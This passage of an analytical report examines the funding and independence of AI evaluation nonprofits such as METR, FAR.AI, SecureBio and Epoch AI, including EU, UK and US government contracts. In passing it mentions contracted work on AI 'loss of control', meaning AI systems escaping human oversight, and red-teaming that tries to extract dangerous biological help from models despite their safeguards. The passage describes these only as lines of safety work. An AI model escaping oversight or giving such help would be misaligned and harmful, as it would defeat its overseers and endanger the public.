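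Epoch AI relies more on disclosure and control over what it publishes. It seeks full editorial independence over publishable work, prefers projects with public results, and promises to disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. It made that last promise because it had not revealed OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath until December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu, an Epoch AI co-founder, later acknowledged that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. FrontierMath's newer tier includes 20 problems in a private holdout set, which makes it easier to check whether a high score reflects real ability.

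Epoch AI also invests part of its savings in semiconductor and AI stocks. It argues that the gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. The investment is a reasonable hedge, but it gives an organisation that publishes influential data on the AI industry a financial interest in that industry's growth.

If a government paid for the tests instead, the evaluator would no longer depend on the tested company for its fee, but it could still depend on that company for access to unreleased models and internal records. Apollo's pilot with OpenAI shows how this dependence can limit what an evaluator publishes. Under the terms set out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, from its two public reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable.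 Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the project and the choice of evaluators, but argued that the access fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

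## METR: a small public income beside large donations

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) does work that overlaps with Apollo Research's but won't charge AI companies for it, so it has to rely on donors and governments. Donors supply nearly all of the money. METR received $13.6 million in 2024, almost entirely in contributions. It now also reports support from AISI and a contract with the EU AI Office, but gives no amount for either.

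### From ARC Evals to METR

METR began as ARC Evals, the testing team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded ARC in 2021 to study how to keep AI systems honest and in line with human interests. Beth Barnes, who had also worked on this problem, left OpenAI in 2022 to form the testing team, according to Wikipedia. On 19 September 2023 the team announced that it planned to leave ARC, and on 4 December it announced its new name, according to METR's *Updates*.

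Open Philanthropy lists two general support grants to ARC, both from before the split: $265,000 in March 2022 and $1.25 million over two years that November. There is no published figure for how much reached Barnes's team. Open Philanthropy described ARC's work as alignment research and didn't mention testing, so Christiano's theoretical projects may have taken much of the money. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* reports that ARC also returned a $1.25 million grant from the FTX Foundation after the FTX exchange collapsed. It also lists Open Philanthropy as ARC's main funder, which is the basis for counting METR among the organisations with effective altruist origins.

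### The first accounts and the Audacious Project

As of August 2026, the latest tax return listed on ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* page was for 2024. Contributions made up 99.7% of METR's income that year. The rest was $36,120 of investment income, and METR reported no fees for its services. It spent $8.2 million and ended the year with $5.4 million in net assets, enough to cover almost eight months of spending at the 2024 rate. Those net assets equal the year's surplus, so the new charity must have started with none.

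Some of METR's 2024 income may have been older donations passed on by another organisation. *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a profile by the data company Impala, lists three organisations that made grants to METR that year: ARC, the donor network Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The largest grant was over $4.5 million and the median was $184,000, so the three together made up a little over a third of METR's contributions. The profile doesn't match the amounts to the donors, but the largest grant may well have come from ARC, which would have been handing over money it had been holding for its former team.

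In October 2024 METR announced a much larger award, about $17 million raised through the Audacious Project, a funding group housed at the nonprofit TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, this was METR's share of about $38 million raised for Canary, a collaboration between METR and RAND to develop tests for dangerous AI capabilities. METR was to use the money to test how well AI systems act as autonomous agents, and to help companies and governments run such tests.

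The award was larger than METR's income for 2024, so METR can't have recorded all of it that year. METR probably receives it in instalments, but didn't say over how many years. Over three years, it would come to $5.7 million a year, about two thirds of what METR spent in 2024.

### What AISI and the EU AI Office pay

METR's current funding statement lists AISI among foundations and individual donors. It mentions the EU AI Office separately, as the customer for a "technical assistance contract". The difference in wording suggests that AISI gave a grant, while the AI Office is buying a service.

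The size of AISI's support does not appear to be public. A grant of £1 million would be about a fifteenth of the money AISI says it has for grants, and just under a tenth of METR's 2024 income. ProPublica's summary of METR's tax return combines government grants with private gifts, so it doesn't show whether AISI paid anything in 2024. METR also describes AISI as a partner, and belongs to a NIST consortium and a Californian cybersecurity task force, but none of these relationships necessarily involves money.

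The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) reported that the European Commission had hired METR, Epoch AI and a testing company called EquiStamp in late 2025. The Commission hired METR and Epoch AI to work on "loss of control", meaning AI systems that escape human oversight. That work was the third of six lots in a tender worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*.

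The European Commission's tender notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, lists the contractors' tasks, which vary by lot. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to set out how a risk could arise and what level of it should cause concern. They then build new tests for the Commission's private use, adapt existing public ones and write a standard procedure for assessing a model. The Commission can also order more complex studies, such as attempts to break a model's safeguards, and receives regular briefings on new developments.

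METR says its part is to support the AI Office's "approach and technical methods" for assessing loss-of-control risks. That sounds more like work on the workshops and the assessment procedure than building software, but the Commission hasn't published how the contractors divide the work.

It hasn't published METR's share of the money either, but the tender's six lots are worth about $10.5 million in total, which is less than METR's part of the Audacious award. If the lots were equal, each would be worth about €1.5 million ($1.75 million), and a third of one would be roughly $585,000. If METR received that third in a single year on top of its 2024 income, the EU would provide 4% of its income. If it received the entire lot, the EU would provide 11%. METR calls the contract "a small part of our income", which fits the lower figure better, and the true share could be lower still if the payments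 run over several years.

METR may have chosen not to disclose the amounts. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) lists funding among the subjects that staff sort into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation. Some funders may have asked for privacy. But METR asks outsiders to trust its independence partly because of who funds it, and they could judge that independence better if METR published the rough percentage of its funding that comes from each public source.

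### Refusing companies' money but using their models

METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also turns down donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct others to make. It tries to reduce other conflicts of interest, and promises to disclose any remaining ones when it reports on the companies concerned.

The rule on employees appears to have become stricter. In an undated fundraising appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR was still willing to take gifts from AI company employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. The newer rule is costly because AI company employees are among the people most likely to give to METR. Many hold valuable shares, and some chose their jobs because they worry about AI risk.

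METR has to compete with industry pay, as Apollo Research did when it was a nonprofit, and METR's appeal described hiring as the main limit on its work. Unlike Apollo, METR has limited its possible sources of money to donors, public bodies and any customers it finds outside the AI industry.

METR does accept free use of the companies' models, and describes the amount it receives as "significant". Companies normally charge for this use by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that tokens are the main product these companies sell, so an evaluator that refuses cash but takes millions of dollars' worth of tokens isn't financially independent.

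This objection is stronger for some uses of the free tokens than for others. Any evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, but METR also uses free tokens for general research and engineering, and would otherwise have to buy them. A company that stopped supplying them would raise METR's expenses, even if it never mentioned a report it disliked. METR doesn't publish an estimate of the tokens' value, and the $13.6 million probably excludes them, since charities don't count donated services as revenue on Form 990.

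Companies have begun to provide METR with other support besides tokens. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace in its offices, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings from what it publishes.

Since METR doesn't accept fees from Anthropic, its other funders are in effect paying for safety checks on a company that could easily afford them. The six people listed as technical staff on METR's 2024 return earned about $1.3 million in total, including pay from a related organisation. On similar pay, keeping the six-person team in Anthropic's offices for a year would cost more than twice the $585,000 estimate for the European contract. METR says independent funding lets it choose the most promising research and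 helps keep its findings accurate. Those are reasonable aims for donors to support, but the arrangement means that METR's costs rise whenever a company gives it more to examine.

The European contract creates a different tension, because METR advises the AI Office, which can fine the companies that supply METR with models and office space. A company might share less with METR if it feared that the AI Office would learn what it shared, which is one reason for METR to have strict rules on who can see that information.

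### Where the donations come from

METR's *Why donate?* says the organisation protects its independence by relying on a wide range of donors. The table sorts the donors named in METR's funding statement, except AISI.

| Tie to effective altruism | Donors |
|---|---|
| Clear | Longview Philanthropy, Effektiv Spenden, Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| None apparent | The Audacious Project, Pew Charitable Trusts, Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Expa.org, Dylan Field |
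| Mixed or uncertain | Individuals from Jane Street, Sijbrandij Foundation, Astralis Foundation, LaCentra-Sumerlin Foundation, David Farhi, Geoff Ralston, Steve Newman |

Longview advises wealthy donors on catastrophic risks and other causes popular in effective altruism. Effektiv Spenden is a German donation platform that promotes effective giving. Jaan Tallinn supplies much of the money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes. The uncertain group is large because it includes private individuals and smaller foundations, and giving to AI safety doesn't by itself make them effective altruists.

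METR doesn't publish what each donor gave, so the number of donors is a poor guide to where its money comes from. The Audacious award is the important exception. METR lists the Gates Foundation, Emerson Collective, the Skoll Foundation and MacKenzie Scott among the funding group's members, but doesn't say which of them funded Canary. These are mainstream American philanthropists, and METR's share of their award was about eleven times what Open Philanthropy had given ARC. METR calls the award its first funding on an institutional scale. METR has therefore diversified its funding a good deal, but mostly within philanthropy.

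Coefficient Giving doesn't appear in METR's list of donors, but some of its money may reach METR indirectly. Gyges claims that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded, and suspects that RAND got the money on the understanding that it would go to METR, but admits to having no proof. RAND had already worked with METR on Canary, so it had its own reasons to choose METR. Even so, if the $10 million figure is right, Coefficient Giving is an important source of METR's money, and the list makes METR look more separate from it than it is. A gift of that size would also make public money a smaller share of METR's total income.

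Gyges treats the origin of the money as important because Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic, and Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there. METR's published ban on gifts covers employees of AI companies but doesn't mention the companies' shareholders. Intermediaries make such a rule harder to apply. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, for example, manages funds for many individual donors, so its name on a grant doesn't show which donor chose to give.

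In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a broader complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that has called for AI companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman argues that all but a few of its members developed with effective altruist funding and share people with one another and with the industry. For example, Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and former chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce, another AI research nonprofit, and the chief executive of Guidelight has worked for both OpenAI and Longview, one of METR's funders.

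Money from the Gates Foundation or Pew would answer the part of this complaint about funding, but it wouldn't change METR's personal connections. METR has disclosed, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Government contracts wouldn't remove those ties either, unless the government required METR to end them as a condition of payment.

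## FAR.AI, SaferAI and the European Commission's AI safety tender

METR's contract with the EU AI Office was one of several that came from a single European Commission call for bids in 2025. Three other nonprofits with effective altruist origins, FAR.AI, SaferAI and SecureBio, jointly won a three-year contract that the Commission had advertised at €1.8 million. This is a small sum for FAR.AI, which leads the group and to which funders committed more than $30 million in 2025, but it may matter more to SaferAI.

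### The six lots

The AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate general-purpose models and the European Commission require companies to reduce a model's risks or restrict its availability. In its tender notice (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032), the Commission cited these powers as its reason for hiring outside specialists. It divided the work into six lots, which bidders could compete for separately.

Lots 1 to 5 each cover one kind of risk and involve similar tasks, including risk workshops, new tests and regular briefings. Lot 6 covers software, cloud support and a method for testing models as agents, which take a series of actions in a web browser or operating system instead of just answering questions.

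The estimate for all six lots rose from €9.08 million in spring 2025 to €9.33 million by 10 July, when the European Commission published the call. The individual lot values add up to the earlier total, so one or more may have increased by then. If the whole €250,000 increase went to Lot 1, it would be worth €2.05 million.

According to Werner's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme. The programme's flat 7% rate for overheads applies only to grants, so bidders for these contracts could include their real overheads in the price.

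EU institutions judge bids in stages. They exclude bidders for reasons such as bankruptcy, fraud or unpaid taxes, and check that the others have the finances and experience to do the job. A small organisation can meet the experience requirement by relying on partners or subcontractors. The institution then compares the offers, usually on both quality and price. The winners did not include in their announcements how this tender weighted quality and price or how many rival bids there were, so it is hard to tell whether the nonprofits won because of their expertise, their prices or a lack of competition.

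### Who won

FAR.AI's group won Lot 1, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. METR and Epoch AI are on Lot 3. The Irish Times reported EquiStamp's contract but didn't specify its subject. EquiStamp may share Lot 3 or have won Lot 6, which fits its engineering work.

The other known winners are more traditional suppliers. The consultancy Technopolis Group leads the work on sociotechnical risks, a category that includes bias and threats to free speech. Its partners include TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis had already helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

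Capgemini, a large French technology and consulting company, leads a group that works on cyber-attacks and includes the consultancy Wavestone and LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) reported this in November 2026, about a year after the Commission hired METR. The tasks match those of Lot 2, but because the date is so late, there is some chance that the contract came from a separate competition.

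| Lot | Risk or product | Advertised value | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN | €1.8m | FAR.AI, SecureBio, SaferAI |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2.0m | Probably Capgemini, Wavestone, LNE |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8m | METR, Epoch AI |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2m | FAR.AI as a subcontractor; leader unknown |
| 5 | Sociotechnical | €1.2m | Technopolis Group and partners |
| 6 | Software for testing agents | €1.08m | Unknown |

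Lots 1 and 3 make up 40% of the advertised total, but some of that money goes to partners and subcontractors without effective altruist origins. If Capgemini's contract is Lot 2, consultancies and their partners lead lots worth about 35% of the total.

These are the Commission's estimates from before the competition. None of the winners' announcements gives a final price, and bidders may have offered to do the work for less. The lots also include complex studies that the Commission orders only when it needs them, so it could spend less than the full amount.

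### What Lot 1 involves

FAR.AI announced the award on 2 February 2026 in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). It is to give the AI Office scenarios for how an attack could happen, tests based on them, and assessments of leading AI models. Besides its two partners, it has three subcontractors: GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for expertise on CBRN threats, and EquiStamp for building the tests.

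The first step is to work out, in workshops with the AI Office, how an AI model could help someone cause harm and how much help would be too much. Without such a threshold, a test score means little. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has already published a calculation of this type. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. On these assumptions, GovAI's Luca Righetti estimated that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The specialists and forecasters who reviewed the estimate gave similar middle values but were very uncertain.

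SecureBio supplies most of the biological tests. It plans to adapt existing tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones for threats they don't cover (SecureBio, 2026). It will also give tests to human experts so that the AI Office can compare a model's score with theirs. FAR.AI's work includes red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous help from a model despite its safeguards.

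The Commission can also order uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help. These can be expensive because researchers must recruit enough people to detect a difference and supervise them while they work. A few large studies could use up much of the budget.

### What the contract is worth to each organisation

The €1.8 million comes to €600,000 a year, or about $700,000, if spread evenly over three years. METR's listed technical staff earned an average of roughly $217,000 in 2024. At that rate, the money would employ three people across all six organisations, with little left for overheads.

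The organisations haven't published how they divide the money. An equal split between all six would give each €100,000 a year. The three main partners would average less than €200,000 a year each, because they have to pay the subcontractors. As the leader, FAR.AI probably receives more than an equal share, and SecureBio may too, since it has a long list of tasks.

In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI reported more than $30 million in donation commitments during 2025, without saying how many years they cover. All of Lot 1 is worth less than 7% of that. FAR.AI describes goals for 2028, so three years is a reasonable guess for the donations too, but the table also shows the result for five. The table treats the $30 million as FAR.AI's only other income.

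| FAR.AI's part of Lot 1 | Amount per year | Public share, donations over three years | Public share, donations over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth | $116,000 | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| One third | $232,000 | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| Half | $348,000 | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| All of it | $696,000 | 6.5% | 10.4% |

A share of 2% to 5% therefore seems most likely. FAR.AI will also receive something from Lot 4, on harmful manipulation, where its job is again red-teaming. It has relevant experience from a study with nearly 3,000 participants, in which it found that OpenAI's GPT-4o was as good at strengthening people's belief in conspiracy theories as at weakening it. But Lot 4 is a third smaller than Lot 1, and a subcontractor wouldn't normally receive most of it. If FAR.AI got a quarter, this would add €100,000 a year.

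The tender also helps narrow the estimate for METR. A third of Lot 3 over three years would be €200,000 a year, under 2% of METR's 2024 income.

FAR.AI plans to use its donations to expand its research team from 15 people to more than 30, start a group working on technical questions in AI policy, and support at least 20 fellows a year. The European contract couldn't pay for this expansion, but it gives FAR.AI work that a donor can't offer, because the results go directly to a regulator with the power to act on them.

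### How varied FAR.AI's funders are

FAR.AI describes its principal supporters as a diverse group and names five: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Neither the European Commission nor any other government body is on the list.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, is connected to effective altruism through Open Philanthropy, which paid for its launch in 2019 with a grant of $55 million. FAR.AI doesn't explain where CSET got the money it passed on. If it came from Open Philanthropy, the list in effect counts one donor twice. That is plausible given CSET's history, but not certain, because CSET has had other funders since its launch.

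Two of the other four, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, have clear ties to effective altruism. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, does not. The AI Safety Fund, which also gave Apollo Research a grant, gets part of its money from leading AI companies, so FAR.AI is helping a regulator assess models from companies that may have paid for a small part of FAR.AI's research. The fund is modest and has several donors, so the financial pressure on FAR.AI is probably slight, but the Commission should still want to know about it.

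Like METR, FAR.AI doesn't publish what each funder gave, so nobody outside it can tell how much it depends on Coefficient Giving.

FAR.AI seems to think it needs a wider range of funders. In its newsletter *From Discovery to Deployment*, which also announced the European award, it said it was seeking support from outside the traditional AI safety community and asked readers for introductions. The newsletter described plans for only the contract's first year, but SecureBio and a later FAR.AI announcement both give its length as three years.

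### SaferAI and GovAI

SaferAI had a second public customer by the time the European work began. On 2 October 2025, DSIT hired it for £63,542.92 to review AISI's methods for assessing risk, according to the award notice, DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *Justification* (2025). DSIT awarded the contract without competition, citing technical grounds that it didn't explain, as it had with Rethink Priorities' first two contracts.

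That reasoning is harder to accept than it was in January 2024. By late 2025 several organisations could have reviewed an institute's methods for assessing AI risk, including GovAI, which has a team working on risk management. But the officials' time needed to run a full competition for a £64,000 contract might have cost more than the competition saved.

The notice is titled just "Justification", apparently because someone copied the name of another document into the wrong field, so a search of titles for "AI" or "risk" would not find it.

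The British contract is worth about €73,000. If SaferAI also received €100,000 to €200,000 a year from Lot 1, it could get €173,000 to €273,000 in public money in a year when both paid. That would be 17% to 27% of its income if the total were €1 million, or 9% to 14% if it were €2 million. Both totals are illustrations, not reported figures. Either range is well above the estimate for FAR.AI, but the British review looks like a single job, and the public share would fall once that payment stopped.

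GovAI depends much less on the tender. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, and a sixth of Lot 1 would cover only about 1% of that. Its spending almost doubled from the year before, and about 60% went on staff. GovAI thanks three institutional donors for the year, all with clear ties to effective altruism: Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. It also received gifts through the donation platforms Giving What We Can and Every.org.

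GovAI's closeness to both the regulator and AI companies may be a bigger issue than the money. One of its researchers, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice, which describes how companies can meet their obligations under the AI Act. GovAI also advises AI companies on their safety policies, and planned research in 2026 on how they can comply with the new laws. It is now helping the regulator decide which capabilities are dangerous. Some overlap is hard to avoid because few people know this subject well, but an organisation that advises companies could be reluctant to recommend a threshold that its contacts there would find very costly.

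### Barriers to bidding

In the summer of 2025, before bids closed on 25 August, a consultant who helps organisations apply for EU contracts complained that AI safety groups were not bidding for them. The consultant said AI contracts worth millions of euros kept going to the same consultancies, which knew the paperwork thoroughly but understood little about AI risk, while safety groups understood the risk but knew little about the paperwork. The consultant used this tender as the main example and offered free help with applications. The complaint may be right, though the consultant had a commercial interest in finding more bidders.

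Nonprofits were allowed to bid, but they faced practical barriers. A bidder needed at least one substantial earlier project as a reference, and published research would help. The consultant advised organisations with fewer than 15 people to find a partner. Those with 15 to 50 people might be able to bid alone, and those with more than 50 people and three years of history could expect to do so.

The results answer much of the complaint. AI safety groups did bid, and they won at least two of the six lots. It also didn't matter that FAR.AI, SecureBio, METR and Epoch AI are American. The consultant's appeal probably had little to do with their success, because the Commission had announced its plans in the spring and assembling a group of six organisations takes time.

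The complaint about consultancies is still partly valid. They lead the work on sociotechnical risks and apparently on cyber-attacks, the largest lot. But both consultancies have specialist partners. Capgemini is working with a national testing laboratory, and Technopolis brought in Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit that examines automated decisions for bias. On these two subjects, experts from outside the AI safety community have at least as good a claim to the work as those within it.

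The Lot 1 bidders made up for their small size by partnering, but this split a moderate sum between six organisations, each with its own management costs. FAR.AI could afford to coordinate the bid because donors paid for most of its staff. A new group without such donors would have to write the application unpaid, with no guarantee of winning, and might receive only €100,000 a year if it won.

Requiring a reference project favours organisations that already have public-sector customers. SecureBio could cite an earlier contract with CAISI. SaferAI signed its British contract five weeks after the European deadline, too late to use it in this bid. It can cite both projects in its next one.

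## SecureBio and the American framework contract for biological tests

SecureBio's American contract, which it could cite in its European bid, is a framework agreement with NIST from August 2025. The ceiling is $3 million, but NIST had committed only $331,800 to SecureBio by May 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, gave SecureBio $17.2 million in 2026.

### From pandemics to AI models

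SecureBio is a research charity in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that began by working on pandemics. Its Detection division sequences genetic material from wastewater and nasal swabs to look for dangerous viruses not yet on any watch list. Its AI division tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon.

Open Philanthropy awarded SecureBio a three-year grant of $1,420,937, probably in late 2022, for research on risks from biotechnology. It later gave $570,000 for work on early warning of outbreaks. According to Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio*, a third grant in November 2024 provided $4 million over three years for general support.

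These grants come to about 40% of SecureBio's income from 2022 to 2024, which Grantable's *Securebio Inc* puts at $15.1 million in total. Kindora's *SECUREBIO INC* lists other donors with ties to effective altruism, such as Founders Pledge and Effective Ventures, but their recorded gifts add only about $460,000. More came through Vanguard's and Fidelity's charitable funds, which let donors stay anonymous. SecureBio counts as an organisation with effective altruist origins because Open Philanthropy is by far its largest known early donor, but the public figures don't prove that donors with ties to effective altruism gave more than half of its founding money.

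The AI division's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, with photographs and microscope images, about problems in laboratory work with viruses. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes it as a test of practical troubleshooting, which is harder to learn from a textbook than facts about viruses. Open Philanthropy paid $37,000 for a follow-up study of how experts score when they work as a group, according to Good Ventures' *SecureBio*. SecureBio now reports that frontier models outscore every human expert it has tested, even in the expert's own specialty.

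A high score doesn't show that a model could help a novice carry out an attack. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, acknowledge that the link between test scores and real-world risk is still an open question. SecureBio's newer tests come closer to measuring that risk by having AI agents do parts of the work, such as using specialised software to redesign viral proteins. In one test, agents could use the design tools but were unreliable over a series of steps.

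### How the NIST agreement works

NIST arranged access to this expertise through a basic ordering agreement. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* explains that agencies use these agreements when they can't yet specify the requirements, quantities or prices. Under American procurement rules, the agreement isn't a contract and doesn't guarantee any orders. NIST commits money only when it issues a task order for specific work.

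On 14 August 2025 NIST made agreements with five suppliers: SecureBio, Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group and Signature Science. According to NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), the first ordering period ran until 17 August 2026, and NIST has four one-year extension options. Using all four would extend the agreements to August 2030.

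NIST stated a "total agreement ceiling value" of $3 million but did not specify whether the suppliers share it or have $3 million each. The table shows what each reading would mean for SecureBio if NIST spent the full amount evenly over five years. The calculation for a shared ceiling divides the $3 million equally among the suppliers. Both calculations add the money to SecureBio's 2024 income of $7.3 million.

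| Ceiling | SecureBio's total | Amount per year | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by five suppliers | $0.6m | $120,000 | 1.6% |
| Separate for each supplier | $3.0m | $600,000 | 7.6% |

A shared ceiling is more likely. When it announced its own agreement, Signature Science (2025) wrote that CAISI would award task orders "under a $3M ceiling", and did not suggest that the whole amount was available to one company. The award records for Battelle and SecureBio both show $3 million, but agencies often enter the full shared ceiling on every supplier's record. Adding up all the suppliers' records would then make a $3 million programme appear to be worth $15 million.

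### One order so far

The only task order on record for SecureBio, number 1333ND26FNB100001, took effect on 17 October 2025 and committed $331,800. Federal Compass calculates that this is 11% of the ceiling. If the suppliers share the ceiling, orders to the other four also count towards it, so NIST may have used much more than 11%.

The total had not changed by May 2026, when Sweetspot's *SECUREBIO INC* listed one federal award and no subawards. NIST had until August 2026 to decide on the first extension, so the May figures can't show whether it used the option or whether SecureBio received any later orders. SecureBio had registered as a federal contractor in March 2023, 31 months before its first order.

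The three research scientists listed on SecureBio's 2024 tax return earned an average of about $125,000. At that rate, the order would pay fewer than three scientists for a year, before overheads.

SecureBio also has to compete for further orders with organisations that have much more experience of government work. Signature Science, a subsidiary of the Southwest Research Institute, has sold AI safety services since 2023. Its red-teaming and laboratory uplift studies overlap with SecureBio's work. Battelle is a nonprofit too, but it manages national laboratories for the government and doesn't depend on donors.

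### Other federal work

METR, Epoch AI and FAR.AI are also American, but none names a US agency as a paying customer. METR and Epoch AI name British and European public bodies, so they would have little reason to leave out a large American contract. They could still have small jobs or subcontracts they haven't listed.

Part of the reason may be how NIST buys. In September 2025 it ordered tests of frontier models' cyber capabilities from the contractor Analygence, for up to $2,095,338. According to HigherGov, NIST placed the order through an existing cybersecurity framework, reserved it for small businesses and received two bids. American rules generally define a small business as one that operates for profit, so a nonprofit couldn't have won the order, though it could have worked for the winner as a subcontractor.

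NIST put no such restriction on the biology agreements. It also used simplified purchasing rules, which reduce the paperwork for bidders. These choices can matter as much to a small nonprofit as the quality of its tests.

### The British biology contracts

AISI started buying biological tests before NIST did, but neither of two contracts from 2024 went to SecureBio. The first, worth £235,084, went in January to FutureHouse, a San Francisco nonprofit that builds AI for scientific research. It was for "tool-enabled" biology evaluations, presumably tests in which a model can use software as well as answer questions. DSIT (2024) awarded it without competition, giving the same unexplained technical reasons as in its first contracts with Rethink Priorities. An official entered the price as the contract's title, so a search of titles for "biology" would miss it.

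In July AISI paid for automated tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities. Deloitte's British firm won the £400,000 contract against three other bidders, according to DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). DSIT didn't name the losing bidders, so SecureBio may have been one of them.

The two contracts together were worth about $825,000, two and a half times as much as SecureBio's order from NIST. Eric Schmidt was FutureHouse's main backer when it started, so neither supplier counts as having effective altruist origins. Demand for biological tests has grown in both the United States and Europe, but most of the known money has gone to other organisations.

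### SecureBio's other income

SecureBio's latest available tax return is for 2024. SecureBio received its first federal order in October 2025, so none of its 2024 income was federal. Its income grew by $3 million from 2023 to 2024, and the $4 million grant from Open Philanthropy could explain all of that growth if SecureBio recorded the full amount at once.

Open Philanthropy gave another $3.43 million for pathogen detection in February 2025, according to Good Ventures' *SecureBio*. The AI division then received a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, but Mueller and Donoughe don't state the amount. The table lists the known public money alongside the other sources.

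| Source | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $17.2m, for Detection only | 2026 |
| Open Philanthropy, five grants | $9.46m | By March 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving, for the AI division | Not published | 2025 |
| AI Safety Fund, at least two grants | Not published | By December 2025 |
| Fees and licences from AI companies | Not published | 2025 and 2026 |
| NIST task order | $331,800 | October 2025 |
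| European contract, estimated | $116,000–$232,000 a year | From 2026 |

The European estimate assumes that SecureBio receives between a sixth and a third of its group's contract. If a year of that money and the whole NIST order are added to SecureBio's 2024 income, public money makes up 6% to 7% of the total. If the OpenAI Foundation's grant also arrives in that year, the share falls to about 2%. SecureBio's AI division tripled its staff in 2025, so the organization's other income has probably grown since 2024, and both estimates may be too high.

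Public money matters more to the AI division than these percentages suggest, because the division can't use the OpenAI Foundation's grant or the money for pathogen detection. SecureBio doesn't publish a separate budget for the AI division. If the division spent $3 million a year, the NIST order and a sixth of the European contract would cover 15% of that in a year when both paid.

The government still spends much less on this work than Coefficient Giving, which expects its biosecurity team to direct more than $100 million in 2026. That is over thirty times the most NIST could spend under the framework agreement over five years.

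### Money from AI companies

AI companies pay SecureBio to assess new models before release and for licences to use its tests. SecureBio has also supplied lists of dangerous biological topics, which developers use to filter their models' training data.

The AI Safety Fund, which the leading companies partly finance, paid for work on the Virology Capabilities Test. It later gave SecureBio a second grant, for testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The Frontier Model Forum chose that round's recipients from more than 100 proposals. Their grants averaged over $450,000, so if SecureBio's was typical, it was larger than the NIST order.

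SecureBio's policy on direct payment falls between those of METR, which refuses it, and Apollo Research, which charges market prices. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments without payment. It never lets payment depend on the result, and it promises to disclose in each public report whether the company paid. Companies can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to hide poor results.

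Fees that only cover costs can keep the AI division busy without making it less dependent on donors. Licences are more promising because SecureBio can sell the same test several times. Mueller and Donoughe describe licensing as a move towards "a more durable model". They mention the government contracts separately, as steps towards making evaluation a regular part of AI governance.

The OpenAI Foundation's grant raises a different problem, because the foundation and OpenAI have almost the same board, and SecureBio's AI division assesses OpenAI's models. SecureBio keeps its two divisions' leadership and budgets separate, and the grant doesn't limit what either can publish. But the grant is meant to pay for about a year of work, so SecureBio has a reason to avoid offending OpenAI if it hopes for another.

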